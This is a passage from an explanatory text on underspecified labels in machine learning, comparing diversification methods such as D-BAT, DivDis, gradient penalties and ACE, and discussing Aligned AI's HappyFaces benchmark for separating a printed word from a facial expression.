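The expression in the large brackets is the chance that the networks would disagree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 for the shop assistant and the second gives it 0.2. The chance that the first picks "happy" and the second "not happy" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total chance of disagreement is therefore 0.74, and the loss is about 0.30. If the second network also gave "happy" 0.9, the chance of disagreement would be 0.18 and the loss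 about 1.71.

If the first network gives a photograph a 0.5 probability of being "happy", the chance of disagreement is 0.5 whatever the second network predicts, so the photograph has no effect on the second network's training. D-BAT therefore pushes the second network to disagree mainly where the first is confident. This works well for polite smiles, which a smile detector would confidently label "happy".

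Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, D-BAT makes the second model rely on a different feature from the first. In the labelled data, two features, each either present or absent, always match each other and the label. The first model relies entirely on one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only inputs in which the two features differ. A second model that minimises the D-BAT loss then relies entirely on the other feature.

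Smiles and pleasure illustrate the proof. The first model gives the polite smiler a probability of 1 of being happy, so the loss for that photograph reduces to −log p₂(0), which is lowest when the second model gives her a probability of 0. For an unsmiling but pleased person, the first model gives a probability of 0, so the loss reduces to −log p₂(1), which is lowest when the second model gives a probability of 1. A second model that gives these answers and also fits the labelled photographs follows the pleasure reading. But the proof leaves out everything else in a photograph, and a real network could find a third feature that separates the two kinds of cross case.

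D-BAT comes from a worst-case argument about how wrong the first model might be on new data. If some rule is correct on both the labelled and the new data, it is one of the rules that fit the labelled data. The first model's error on the new data therefore cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever of those rules disagrees with it most. Training a second model to fit the labelled data but disagree with the first as much as possible on the new data estimates this upper limit. It is safe to assume that a correct rule exists for cars and trucks, but the assumption can fail for "happy", because the labeller may have no settled view about polite smiles. The second model can then still show how far another permissible reading differs from the first, but the difference no longer measures error.

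Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but they advise against it because training was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated rules rather than finding the simplest one. The four rules that fit the photographs of pleased smilers illustrate one way this could happen. "Smiling and pleased" and "smiling or pleased" give opposite answers on every cross case, as do "smiling" and "pleased", so both pairs get the same D-BAT loss. If a smile detector is trained first and then kept fixed, "pleased" is the only one of the four rules that disagrees with it on every cross case.

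DivDis trains all its heads at once, but its objective can distinguish between these pairs. On the 100 photographs, the mutual information and both balance terms are zero for "smiling" and "pleased". For the pair "smiling and pleased" and "smiling or pleased", the mutual information is 0.08 and both balance terms would be positive.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

The groups disagreed about whether mutual information is a suitable measure. Pagliardini and colleagues call it "theoretically the wrong measure to use". They tested a version of the problem with points on a plane, where one classifier was fixed to use one coordinate. The classifier that disagreed with it most used the other coordinate, as they wanted. The classifier that had the least mutual information with the fixed one was a diagonal line that mixed both coordinates.

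Their objection is correct for the data they used, because they drew the unlabelled points only from the two quarters where the coordinates imply different labels. In the happiness example, this would mean keeping the 50 cross cases and discarding the other photographs. The smile head and the pleasure head would then always give opposite answers, and their mutual information would be 0.69, the maximum. Because DivDis minimises mutual information, it would move the heads away from these rules, towards some muddled rule that calls half the polite smilers happy. But the unlabelled points that Lee and colleagues describe cover all four quarters, and when the quarters are evenly mixed, the two coordinates are independent.

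D-BAT, by contrast, works best on cross cases alone, because its loss rewards disagreement on every unlabelled photograph, including those of pleased smilers, where both readings imply "happy". On those photographs, the loss conflicts with the labelled data. A small α limits this conflict, and in experiments by Pagliardini and colleagues the best value ranged from one millionth to 1. They preferred small values when the unlabelled data resembled the labelled data, because strong pressure to disagree could cause the second model to make mistakes.

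D-BAT also has the practical advantage of working with very small batches, because its loss is computed separately for each photograph. Mutual information depends on how often combinations of answers occur, which a program can estimate well only from many photographs.

A more troublesome failure can occur when the labelled and unlabelled data differ in some irrelevant way. Suppose the labelled photographs come from a studio and the unlabelled ones from phones. The second D-BAT model could then detect smiles in studio photographs and reverse its answer for phone photographs. It would fit every label and disagree with the first model on the unlabelled photographs without learning anything about pleasure. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature, and they suspect that larger networks find such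 shortcuts more easily.

Independence rules out an exact reversal, but a DivDis head could still detect smiles in the studio and respond to, say, background brightness in phone photographs. If brightness and smiling were unrelated, its answers there would be independent of the smile head's. Disagreement between two heads is therefore a reason to look for a second reading, but the developer still has to check whether there is one.

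The choice of unlabelled images made a large difference in one of the D-BAT experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues used digit-and-vehicle images like those of Shah and colleagues and tested whether a network could recognise the vehicle when the digit was random. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images also paired digits with cars and trucks in all combinations, and 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Unlabelled data from a different source still helped, but much less. Random pictures of people may likewise be a poor substitute for pictures of people who smile without feeling pleasure or feel pleasure without smiling.

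### Separating input gradients instead of answers

An older approach needs no unlabelled data during training. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many classifiers in parallel and penalised them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input. They measured sensitivity by the input gradient, a list that records how much the classifier's output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and an input h, the penalty is

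∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose an input had only two numbers, one for how broadly a person smiles and one for the strength of other signs of pleasure. Two smile detectors might both have the gradient (1, 0), for a penalty of 1. A smile detector and a pleasure detector would have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a penalty of 0. In practice, the input h is often the output of a shared network that has already processed the image.

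Teney and colleagues compute the penalty only on the labelled examples. Every classifier must give nearly the same answers there, but the slopes of their outputs can differ, so their answers move apart on inputs further from those examples. The method is therefore useful when nobody has suitable unlabelled photographs, but the developer cannot influence which new photographs the classifiers will disagree about.

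Different gradients do not guarantee different readings either. One classifier could detect a smile from the left corner of the mouth and another from the right corner. Their gradients would not overlap, but both would label the shop assistant "happy". Pagliardini and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. When they tested the gradient method with two classifiers on pairs of digits, neither classifier captured either digit particularly well. They suggest that the method needs more classifiers, and Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

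One dataset in the gradient research has labels that allow rival readings. It consists of photographs of six activities, and in the training data each activity always takes place in one kind of setting. All the climbers, for instance, are on rock, while the test photographs show climbers on ice. With 64 classifiers, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the best one only slightly, from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues point out that the same photographs and labels could have been used for a task of recognising places instead of activities. They conclude that the information needed to decide between the two tasks has to come from elsewhere, and that a developer can supply it after training, when choosing among the classifiers.

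### The basic demonstration on birds

The standard early test of DivDis uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the original training data, most waterbirds are in front of water and most landbirds are in front of land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the labelled data and called the result Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". A classifier can then get every label right using only the background.

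The unlabelled data still contained all four combinations of bird and background. Pagliardini and colleagues, who used the original dataset, report that each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds in these images. The mix rate is therefore about 50%, as in the example with 100 photographs.

The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations it handles worst. Random guessing would score 50%.

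| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 7.0% |
| Two models with separated input gradients | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| The same kind of ensemble, with one network selected using extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis without the balance term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The ordinary network scored 7.0% on its worst group, far below chance, which means it consistently classified those birds by the background. DivDis trained two heads, and one of them classified mostly by the bird.

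Lee and colleagues selected that head using 16 extra labels for images on which the heads disagreed most. The ordinary ensemble gained almost nothing from the same kind of selection, so the labels alone don't explain the high score. They can only help if training has already produced a hypothesis worth selecting. The balance term made a smaller difference, and its exact setting was not critical. On the original Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% with a ratio of only 0.1 for the expected shares.

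The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient method, which had no access to the unlabelled images and usually involves many more than two classifiers. Lee and colleagues also used their own implementation of it. The comparison with the ordinary ensemble is more informative, because two networks that were not trained to disagree did not recover the bird.

These 2022 results showed that the idea can work under complete correlation, but the conditions were close to ideal. The bird and the background are both plainly visible, the researchers knew in advance that these were the two candidates, and half of their unlabelled examples separated the two. Pleasure is often much harder to see than a bird, so a head may not be able to detect it even if the objective rewards detecting it.

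On real medical images, the improvement was much smaller. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays, where a classifier can rely on the chest drain as a shortcut. For patients without a drain, the area under the curve rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. The area under the curve is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The unlabelled images again contained equal numbers with and without a drain, so a well-chosen mixture isn't always enough for a large gain.

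### When several hypotheses become one answer

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same tools to a different problem, test-time adaptation, in which a classifier continues to adjust itself after training as it processes new unlabelled images. This helps with images that are blurred or noisy in ways the training data were not.

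When no labels are available, many such methods minimise entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. For two labels, entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5, 0.33 when they have 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one label is certain. Lowering entropy makes a classifier more confident but does not determine which answer it becomes confident in. A classifier that gives the polite smile a probability of 0.5 could lower its entropy equally by moving to 0.99 or 0.01.

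Shamsi and colleagues ran an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on the same kind of heavily blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same in every run, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, at 34.6%. Nobody could have picked out the best run from the entropy scores alone. This is another case of underspecification, except that here the hypotheses fit an unlabelled objective equally well instead of a set of labels.

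Their own method keeps three copies of the classifier. The copies share most of their weights and differ only in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. A penalty keeps the copies different as they adapt. One version of the penalty increases the differences between their predictions, and another makes their input gradients differ, as in the method of Teney and colleagues. The method then combines the three copies' predictions into a single answer.

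On one network and a mixture of 15 kinds of image damage, DeYO reached 57.05% accuracy. Three copies without the penalty reached 60.56%, and three copies with the gradient penalty reached 61.36%. Most of the improvement in this test thus came from combining copies, and the added diversity contributed 0.8 percentage points.

Combining predictions makes sense for a blurred photograph of a dog, because the photograph has a correct label and the copies' errors may partly cancel out. It does not help find the readings of "happy". Suppose two copies give the polite smile a probability of 0.95 and the third gives it 0.05. The average is 0.65, so the combined classifier labels the shop assistant "happy" with moderate confidence. The output would be the same if all three copies gave her 0.65. The copies may have learned two rival readings in the first case, while in the second they may share one reading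 and be unsure whether she fits it. A developer can tell these cases apart only by keeping the separate predictions.

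## How often must two readings come apart in the unlabelled data?

Smiling and pleasure differed in half of the 100 photographs in the example, but few real collections contain that many polite smiles. The mix rate is the share of the unlabelled data that are cross cases, and both earlier methods depend heavily on it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis works best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give a proof that explains these two values and propose a method, ACE, that needs only a minimum mix rate.

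The mix rate depends on both the pair of readings and the collection of inputs. The same photographs of office workers might have a mix rate of 0.1 for smiling and pleasure but 0.4 for smiling and life satisfaction. If the mix rate is zero, the unlabelled photographs, like the labelled ones, include none on which the two readings differ, so no amount of disagreement on them can separate the readings.

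### The mix rate that each loss assumes

Daniels and colleagues adapt a test from forecasting theory, where a scoring rule is proper if no forecast can get a better expected score than the true probabilities. Their version replaces the true probabilities with the correct pair of heads, meaning the pair that follows the two readings exactly and with full confidence. A loss is proper if no other pair can get a lower loss.

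DivDis minimises mutual information, which is never below zero and equals zero only when the heads' answers are independent. The correct pair therefore gets the lowest possible value only if the readings themselves are independent in the unlabelled data. Let s be the share of people who smile and p the share who feel pleasure. If smiling and pleasure are independent, the share of people with one but not the other is

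r* = s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p

DivDis is proper only if the mix rate equals r*, the rate at which the two readings would disagree if they were independent. If half of the people smile and half feel pleasure, r* is 0.5, but if only a fifth smile and a fifth feel pleasure, it is 0.32. For yes-or-no readings, a mix rate equal to r* also implies that the readings are independent.

The proof leaves out the balance term in the DivDis objective. Including it would not help, because it would only add the condition that each reading applies to the share of photographs the developer expects.

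D-BAT's loss on each unlabelled photograph is lowest when the two models are certain to disagree about it. The correct pair can achieve this on every photograph only if the two readings always differ, so D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1.

### The 100 photographs with only ten cross cases

Now suppose the 100 unlabelled photographs are more ordinary. In 45 the person smiles and feels pleasure, in 45 they do neither, in 5 they only smile, and in 5 they only feel pleasure. The mix rate is 0.1. The smile head and the pleasure head still label 50 photographs "happy" each, so both balance terms are zero, but their answers now agree on 90 photographs. Their mutual information is

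0.9 × log(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.37

It was zero at a mix rate of 0.5. DivDis now favours a wrong but independent pair, such as the smile head and a head that detects smiles in the labelled photographs but background brightness in the unlabelled ones.

The proposition concerns only the loss on the unlabelled data, and the loss on the labelled data discourages independent heads. Any head that is independent of the smile head must disagree with it on 50 photographs. Only 10 are cross cases, so the head must give wrong answers on at least 40 of the 90 photographs that resemble the labelled ones. If it gets all 90 right, the lowest mutual information it can reach is 0.37, which it achieves by following the pleasure reading. DivDis can therefore still succeed at a low mix rate, as long as the network cannot easily treat labelled and unlabelled photographs differently.

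The same conflict is stronger in D-BAT. If both models give their answers a probability of 0.99, the loss on a photograph is 0.02 when they disagree and 3.92 when they agree. The correct pair agrees on 90 of the 100 photographs, so its average loss is 3.53. A second model that reverses the smile detector's answer on every photograph has an average loss of only 0.02. Giving the disagreement loss a small weight reduces the pressure towards this reversal, but also towards the pleasure reading.

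### How ACE chooses where the heads should disagree

ACE requires the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. The developer first lists the ways the heads can disagree, called disagreement groups. With two heads and two labels, there are two groups. In one, the first head outputs "happy" and the second outputs "not happy"; in the other, the outputs are reversed. If the first head detects smiling and the second detects pleasure, polite smiles belong in the first group and people who feel pleasure without smiling belong in the second.

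The developer then sets a lower bound on the mix rate. A total bound of 0.1, split equally between the two groups, gives each a bound of 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by the 100 photographs gives k = 5, so ACE will look for five photographs in each group.

The program finds them by calculating the probability of the required combination of answers for every photograph. Suppose that early in training the first head gives "happy" a probability of 0.95 for the shop assistant, while the second gives it 0.7. The probability of "happy" from the first and "not happy" from the second is 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285. For a clearly delighted customer, the heads might give 0.95 and 0.97, and the same calculation gives 0.0285. The program ranks all the photographs by this probability and keeps the top k, those on which the heads already disagree most in that direction.

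Next, ACE treats the disagreement as if it were correct. It replaces the heads' probabilities for the selected photographs with definite labels, a step called hardening. If the shop assistant is among the top five, the first head gets the target "happy" and the second gets "not happy". Her contribution to the loss is

−log p₁(happy) − log p₂(not happy)

This loss term is about 1.26 at first and drops to 0.16 if the second head's probability of "happy" falls to 0.1. The program repeats the selection for the other group. Photographs outside both selections add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree about them.

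The hard targets also make the heads disagree confidently. The DivDis loss doesn't guarantee this, since a head that gives every unlabelled photograph a probability of 0.5 has zero mutual information with any other head. Under ACE, a head that gives the selected photographs a probability of 0.5 still has a substantial loss.

Training a network on its own hardened answers, a form of self-training, can entrench early mistakes. At the start, both heads have probably learned to detect smiles, and the five photographs they disagree about most may differ from the rest only by chance. ACE therefore starts with a bound of zero and raises it in equal steps after each pass through the data. The heads first have to disagree about a few photographs, ideally the clearest polite smiles, and later about more.

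Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Aligned AI, a company that paid for part of the research. A grant from the US National Institute on Aging paid for another part. Fortune (2023), citing co-author Rebecca Gorman, reported that a patent for ACE was pending.

### A proper loss can still accept a wrong pair

Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE is proper if and only if the bound for each group is no higher than that group's true share. The correct pair then disagrees about at least k photographs in each direction. It ranks them at the top, labels them correctly and has zero loss. If the bound is too high, the top k must include photographs on which the readings agree, and the loss penalises the correct pair for them.

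The table shows the loss of the correct pair in collections of 100 photographs with different mix rates. The two kinds of cross case are equally common, and ACE has a total bound of 0.1. The DivDis column assumes fully certain heads, while the other two columns assume that each head gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The ACE figures are averages over the selected photographs.

| Mix rate | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT | ACE with a bound of 0.1 |
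|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 3.77 | 2.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 2.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A loss must be proper for the correct pair to have the lowest loss, but that is not enough to find the pair. Ordinary training on the labelled photographs is also proper, because the correct pair makes no mistakes on them, but neither do two identical smile detectors. A loss identifies the correct pair only if every other pair does worse, and ACE does not meet this stricter condition. At a mix rate of 0.5, a second head could detect smiles in 90 of the photographs and give the opposite answer in ten taken at night. If those ten showed five smiling people and five others, the pair would satisfy a bound of 0.1 without any information about pleasure.

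The two groups do rule out some wrong pairs. Of the four simple rules that fit the photographs of pleased smilers, "smiling" and "smiling and pleased" disagree only about polite smiles, so one group is empty. Every other pair of these rules also leaves one group empty, except "smiling" and "pleased", which disagree in both directions. If ACE has a positive bound for each group, only this pair can have zero loss.

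The proof ranks all the unlabelled inputs together, but real training processes them in batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled images, so a group bound of 0.05 selects three images per batch. If polite smiles make up exactly 5% of a large collection, about 37% of random batches will contain fewer than three. In those batches, ACE pushes the classifiers to disagree on at least one image that isn't a polite smile, even though the bound is correct for the collection as a whole. It is therefore safer to set the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate.

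### Six datasets at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets in which two readings are perfectly correlated in the labelled data. One consists of points on a plane, and two pair a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle or a piece of clothing. The others are Waterbirds-CC, a set of celebrity photographs and a set of sentence pairs. The labelled celebrities are either blond women or dark-haired men, so the label could refer to hair colour or gender. In the labelled sentence pairs, the second sentence contradicts the first exactly when a negation word such as "never" appears.

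The researchers tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each method, they trained two classifiers and measured how well these captured both readings. This measure suits "happy" better than the usual one, worst-group accuracy on a single correct reading, because neither smiling nor pleasure is simply a mistaken reading.

Averaged over the datasets, ACE did better than the earlier methods when its bound on the mix rate held and was fairly close to the true rate. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy as the mix rate moved away from the one their losses assume. Even where DivDis did well, it captured some readings better than others. On the bird and celebrity datasets, it captured bird type and hair colour better than background and gender, although an ordinary network relies more on background and gender.

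On the three more realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had about the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, even those where the bound was false. This fits the theory less well, but the rising schedule probably explains part of it. Without the schedule, ACE did much worse at low mix rates with a bound of 0.5, but only slightly worse with a bound of 0.1. The heads may learn to separate the readings while the bound is still low, then keep most of what they learned after it rises too high.

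ACE's results also depended on how it counted the groups. At a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women made up 49% of the unlabelled celebrities and blond men only 1%. A total bound of 0.1 is well below the mix rate, but dividing it equally gives each group a bound of 0.05, which is five times the true share of blond men. For the three unbalanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore combined the groups, so that nearly all the selected images could come from the more common one. This improved the results on those datasets, but separate groups worked better on the balanced ones.

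The choice matters for "happy" because the two kinds of cross case are unlikely to be equally common. Photographs from shop counters may contain many polite smiles and hardly anyone quietly enjoying a crossword. With combined groups, the heads could meet the bound by disagreeing only about polite smiles. The rule "smiling and pleased" would then do as well as "pleased", a problem that separate groups protect against.

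### When the labelled data contain a few exceptions

Correlations in real labelled data are often strong but incomplete. Daniels and colleagues also tested the original Waterbirds, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. The mix rate in the test images is 0.5. The labels always refer to the bird, so a head that classifies by background gets those 240 images wrong and fits the labelled data less well.

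| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE with a bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE with a bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and ACE with a bound of 0.5 did about equally well on birds. Their worst-group accuracies differed by 3.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between DivDis runs. ACE was clearly better on backgrounds, by almost 18 points, and the backgrounds column matters more to someone who wants to find every reading.

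The bound of 0.5 was exactly right for these images. A bound of 0.1 was also true but far too low, and with it ACE hardly improved on an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy and did worse than DivDis. A low bound is safe in the sense of the proposition, but it may require too little disagreement to separate the readings properly.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the second classifier its own labels for the background, which helped D-BAT most. Its average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6% on birds and from 68.7% to 91.8% on backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the first model learned a cleaner rule for backgrounds, so disagreeing with it led the second model more directly to the birds. A developer could likewise ask annotators to label smiles and apparent pleasure separately, but would first have to think of pleasure as a rival reading.

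### Can a developer choose the settings without more labels?

Nobody knows the true mix rate of a new collection, since finding it would require labelling the collection by both readings. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating it by running ACE with many different bounds and picking the highest one before the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) rises. With ten cross cases in 100 photographs, the correct pair's ACE loss is 0.02 at a bound of 0.1 but 2.32 at a bound of 0.2, because half of the selected photographs would then be false disagreements.

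The validation loss gave a very strong signal on the two artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on the bird and celebrity datasets. But the researchers used the true mix rates and test results to set the threshold for a "substantial" rise, and a developer would not have either. They call the threshold ad hoc. The procedure also takes many training runs.

A further weakness, which could matter more for faces, is that the loss rises only if the heads cannot find another way to disagree. If a head can use the lighting to disagree about ten more photographs, the loss stays low and the estimate is too high. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can disagree using unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. Having several real readings would cause a similar problem. If smiling differs from pleasure in 10% of the photographs and from life satisfaction in 40%,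 a bound of 0.4 excludes the pair of smiling and pleasure. The bound affects which readings the heads can find, as well as how well they find them.

The other settings, such as the weight on disagreement, also need choosing. Daniels and colleagues complain that earlier methods chose them using labels from the new data, although the problem assumes that no such labels exist. Lee and colleagues had reported evidence that DivDis can be tuned without those labels. They trained DivDis on Waterbirds with 16 combinations of the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the combinations that did well on held-out labelled data also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the new data. They found a similar pattern on celebrity photographs.

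In a related comparison, they tuned DivDis using average accuracy on the new data, which requires labels but no information about groups, and took the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of DivDis was 85.6% when they tuned for the worst group directly and 81.0% when they tuned for average accuracy. With the same change in tuning, a competing method that trains twice, giving more weight the second time to examples it first got wrong, dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. On the celebrities, DivDis scored 55.0% either way. That was the best result among methods tuned for average accuracy, but the competing method reached 81.1% when tuned for the worst group.

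This evidence comes from the original Waterbirds, where about one labelled image in twenty is a cross case. A network that relies on the background gets those images wrong, so its accuracy on held-out labelled data helps show which rule it has learned. When the correlation is complete, that information disappears, as Daniels and colleagues confirmed on five such datasets. Loss on held-out labelled data was unrelated to error on new data for DivDis, and for ACE a lower loss went with more errors. Labelled data can therefore be enough for tuning when they contain some exceptions, but there is no reason to rely on them when the photographs show only pleased smilers.

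Daniels and colleagues instead add the loss on held-out unlabelled data to the labelled loss. For ACE, this total was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on new data. For DivDis and D-BAT, it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate was close to the one the method assumes. The researchers still used it to set the disagreement weights of all three methods, though they admit it suits DivDis and D-BAT less well. Some of ACE's advantage in the comparisons may therefore come from better tuning rather than a better loss.

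### Collecting photographs in which smile and pleasure differ

None of these experiments measured a mix rate for smiling and felt pleasure. The rate is probably low in everyday photographs, since people often smile when they are enjoying themselves and rarely when they are bored and alone. The customer-service study gives a rough indication for annoyance, as its figures imply that at most 11.7% of all messages looked neutral but came from annoyed writers.

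Collecting a few more unusual cases could help ACE a lot. Suppose that 100 unlabelled photographs include only two polite smiles and two people who are pleased without smiling. Adding seven more cross cases, of both kinds, raises the mix rate just above 0.1, so a total bound of 0.1 becomes true. DivDis would need 92 more cross cases, rather than seven, to reach a mix rate of 0.5. For D-BAT, the developer would have to remove the 96 photographs in which smile and pleasure agree, which requires already knowing how both readings apply to each photograph.

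The number of cross cases matters as well as their share, because a network can't learn to recognise pleasure from four faces. In the video game CoinRun, the coin usually lies at the lower right of a level, so an agent can learn to head there instead of for the coin. According to Fortune, an ACE agent needed 50 examples with the coin in other places before it learned to go for the coin, and Armstrong said that it made good progress with half as many. Signs of pleasure are much subtler than a coin, so a face classifier would probably need more examples.

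The source of the extra photographs also matters. If every polite smile shows someone behind a shop counter and no other photograph does, the heads can disagree about counters rather than smiles. It would be better to include shop workers who are enjoying themselves, and posed smiles from other settings, such as passport offices and family parties. The developer can collect these photographs without deciding whether anyone in them is happy, but must first suspect that polite smiles matter, because nobody can deliberately collect cross cases for a reading they haven't thought of.

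## Has any experiment separated the readings of an affect label?

In 2022 Aligned AI, the company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded, made a benchmark called HappyFaces, which consists of photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. Adding words to photographs is an easy way to make cross cases, whereas polite smiles are hard to find in large numbers.

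The company announced the benchmark in an online post, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which describes HappyFaces as a simple version of a problem that could affect far more capable systems. For example, an AI trained on data about adults might have to deal with a baby, and its training might not settle what its goal requires. The aim is for such a system to work out which goals fit its training and then ask a human which to follow.

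### What the benchmark asks for

HappyFaces has three sets of images. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression, but a program may not use information about which combination an image has. The validation set, on which developers measure their results, contains the four combinations in equal numbers. The company kept back a similar set for final tests.

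A method has to produce two classifiers from these images, one that sorts them by word and one that sorts them by expression. Neither counts as correct. Aligned AI points out that somebody might have wanted a program to extract text from pictures, in which case sorting by expression would be wrong.

The printed word "HAPPY" is an odd rival meaning, though, because hardly anyone who calls a person happy means that the word is written on the photograph. It is more like the chest drain in the X-rays, a cue that happens to accompany the label, than like felt pleasure, which people might mean by "happy".

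The company set two targets. One is the lowest mix rate at which a method's performance exceeds 0.9, with both classifiers right on more than 90% of the test images. The other is the method's average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where a perfect method scores 1. Both targets favor methods that need few cross cases. The eventual goal is a method that can detect the ambiguity from a single image.

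### Why a score of 0.75 needs no separation

Aligned AI warns that a method can be right 75% of the time by "mostly random behaviour", so only performance above that level matters. The 75% figure follows from the validation set having equal numbers of each combination. Suppose the set has 100 images, 25 of each combination, and the score is the average of the two classifiers' accuracies. The table gives the result for six pairs of classifiers.

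| Classifier scored on the word | Classifier scored on the expression | Accuracy on the word | Accuracy on the expression | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word | Follows the word | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Follows the smile | Follows the smile | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Guesses on cross cases | Guesses on cross cases | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| "Happy" only if both word and smile are present | The same rule | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
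| "Happy" only if both word and smile are present | "Happy" if either is present | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Follows the word | Follows the smile | 100% | 100% | 1 |

All six pairs get the 50 matching images right, which any method can learn to do from the labelled data. On a cross case, the word and the expression require opposite answers. If both classifiers give the same answer, exactly one of them is right, so two identical classifiers average 50% on cross cases, whatever rule they follow. Such a pair scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

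The fifth pair is more surprising, because its members disagree on every cross case and still score only 0.75. Both are right on a smiling face with "SAD" on it, and both are wrong on an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" on it. So complete disagreement on the cross cases doesn't show that a method has separated the two features.

If a pair makes no mistakes on the matching images and scores s, a fraction 2s − 1 of its answers on the cross cases are right, so a score of 0.9 means 80% on those cases. The rule that both classifiers must exceed 90% is a useful addition, because a perfect word reader paired with a classifier that gets only 85% of the expressions right would still average 0.925.

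### Results on HappyFaces

Aligned AI compared DivDis, which makes the heads' answers independent, with two of its own methods that it had not yet published, "extrapolate" and "extrapolate low data". The best performance was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and the best average over the range from 0% to 30% was 0.903. The company did not say which method produced these figures, but it was most likely the low-data variant, which it had tuned for low mix rates.

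By the calculation above, 0.925 means that about 85% of the answers on cross cases were right, although only one in ten unlabelled images was a cross case. Two classifiers that had learned the same thing would have scored 50%. This is good evidence that a method can find both a printed word and a smile when a single label could refer to either.

The average is harder to judge. A method that never separated the features would score 0.75 at every mix rate, so 0.903 is about 61% of the way from there to a perfect score. A perfect average may also be out of reach, because at a mix rate of 0% the unlabelled images don't help distinguish the word from the expression.

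The comparison somewhat favoured the company's methods, because its second target stops at a mix rate of 30% and DivDis works best at about 50%. The results don't show which method is better when cross cases are plentiful. The company also judged its own unpublished methods on its own benchmark.

Daniels and colleagues later compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets, but HappyFaces was not one of them. Aligned AI reported one other demonstration with facial expressions, in which smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one. ACE separated the expressions from the colours, which are presumably even easier to learn than printed words.

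### Is it only a clustering problem?

Koen Holtman, who commented on the announcement, thought HappyFaces had less to do with unfamiliar situations than with clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. In the simple solution he sketched, a program first sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters. It then finds the cluster that resembles the labelled happy images (A) and the one that resembles the labelled sad images (B), and calls the other two C and D. One classifier labels A and C "happy" and B and D "sad", while the other labels A and D "happy" and B and C "sad".

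If C contains the smiling faces with "SAD" on them, the first classifier follows the expression and the second follows the word. The method needs no training for disagreement. Holtman did not expect it to win, because the clustering step ignores useful information in the labels, and he suggested clustering that uses them.

His solution works only if the four combinations are the most natural way to divide the images. A program might instead group the faces by age, sex or lighting. The risk is greater at a mix rate of 10%, where C and D together make up only a tenth of the images and a program could more easily split one of the large groups. Holtman added that poor results from general clustering might mean developers need more than two classifiers to prepare for every way a label's meaning could split.

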